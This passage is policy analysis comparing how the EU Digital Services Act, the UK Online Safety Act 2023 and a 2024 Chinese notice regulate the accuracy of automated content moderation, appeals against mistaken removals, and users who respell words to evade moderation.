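The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms above a certain size to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report these indicators separately for each official language of the member states. They don't have to do so for a dialect such as South Tyrolean, so the German average can hide poor performance on it. The act doesn't prescribe a formula for the indicators or require platforms to test moderation on altered spelling.

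The act comes closest to addressing deliberate evasion in its rules on risk assessment, which require the largest platforms to analyse how "intentional manipulation" of their service affects risks such as the spread of illegal content. Respelling words to get past a monitor could reasonably count as manipulation, but the act doesn't mention respelling.

The act offers more to people whose posts a platform removes by mistake. Platforms must give reasons for a removal and disclose any use of automation in the decision. All but the smallest must also let users complain, and they may not decide complaints by automated means alone. These rights help a sex educator who notices a removal, but they don't show how many abusive messages a monitor misses.

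The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. Their terms must explain any "proactive technology", such as automated detection, that they use for this purpose. The regulator, Ofcom, must consider how accurate, effective and free of bias such technology is before recommending it in a code of practice. For terrorism and child sexual abuse material, Ofcom can require a service to use accredited technology that meets minimum standards of accuracy. The act sets no general minimum recall for the text classifiers that platforms choose for themselves, and it doesn't mention altered spelling.

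Both laws also put some limits on monitoring. The EU act bars governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what users post, although platforms may monitor voluntarily. In Britain, Ofcom's codes may not recommend proactive technology that analyses private messages. China's 2024 notice, by contrast, targets altered wording directly. Its list of distorted sounds, forms and meanings covers most of the ways people respell words.
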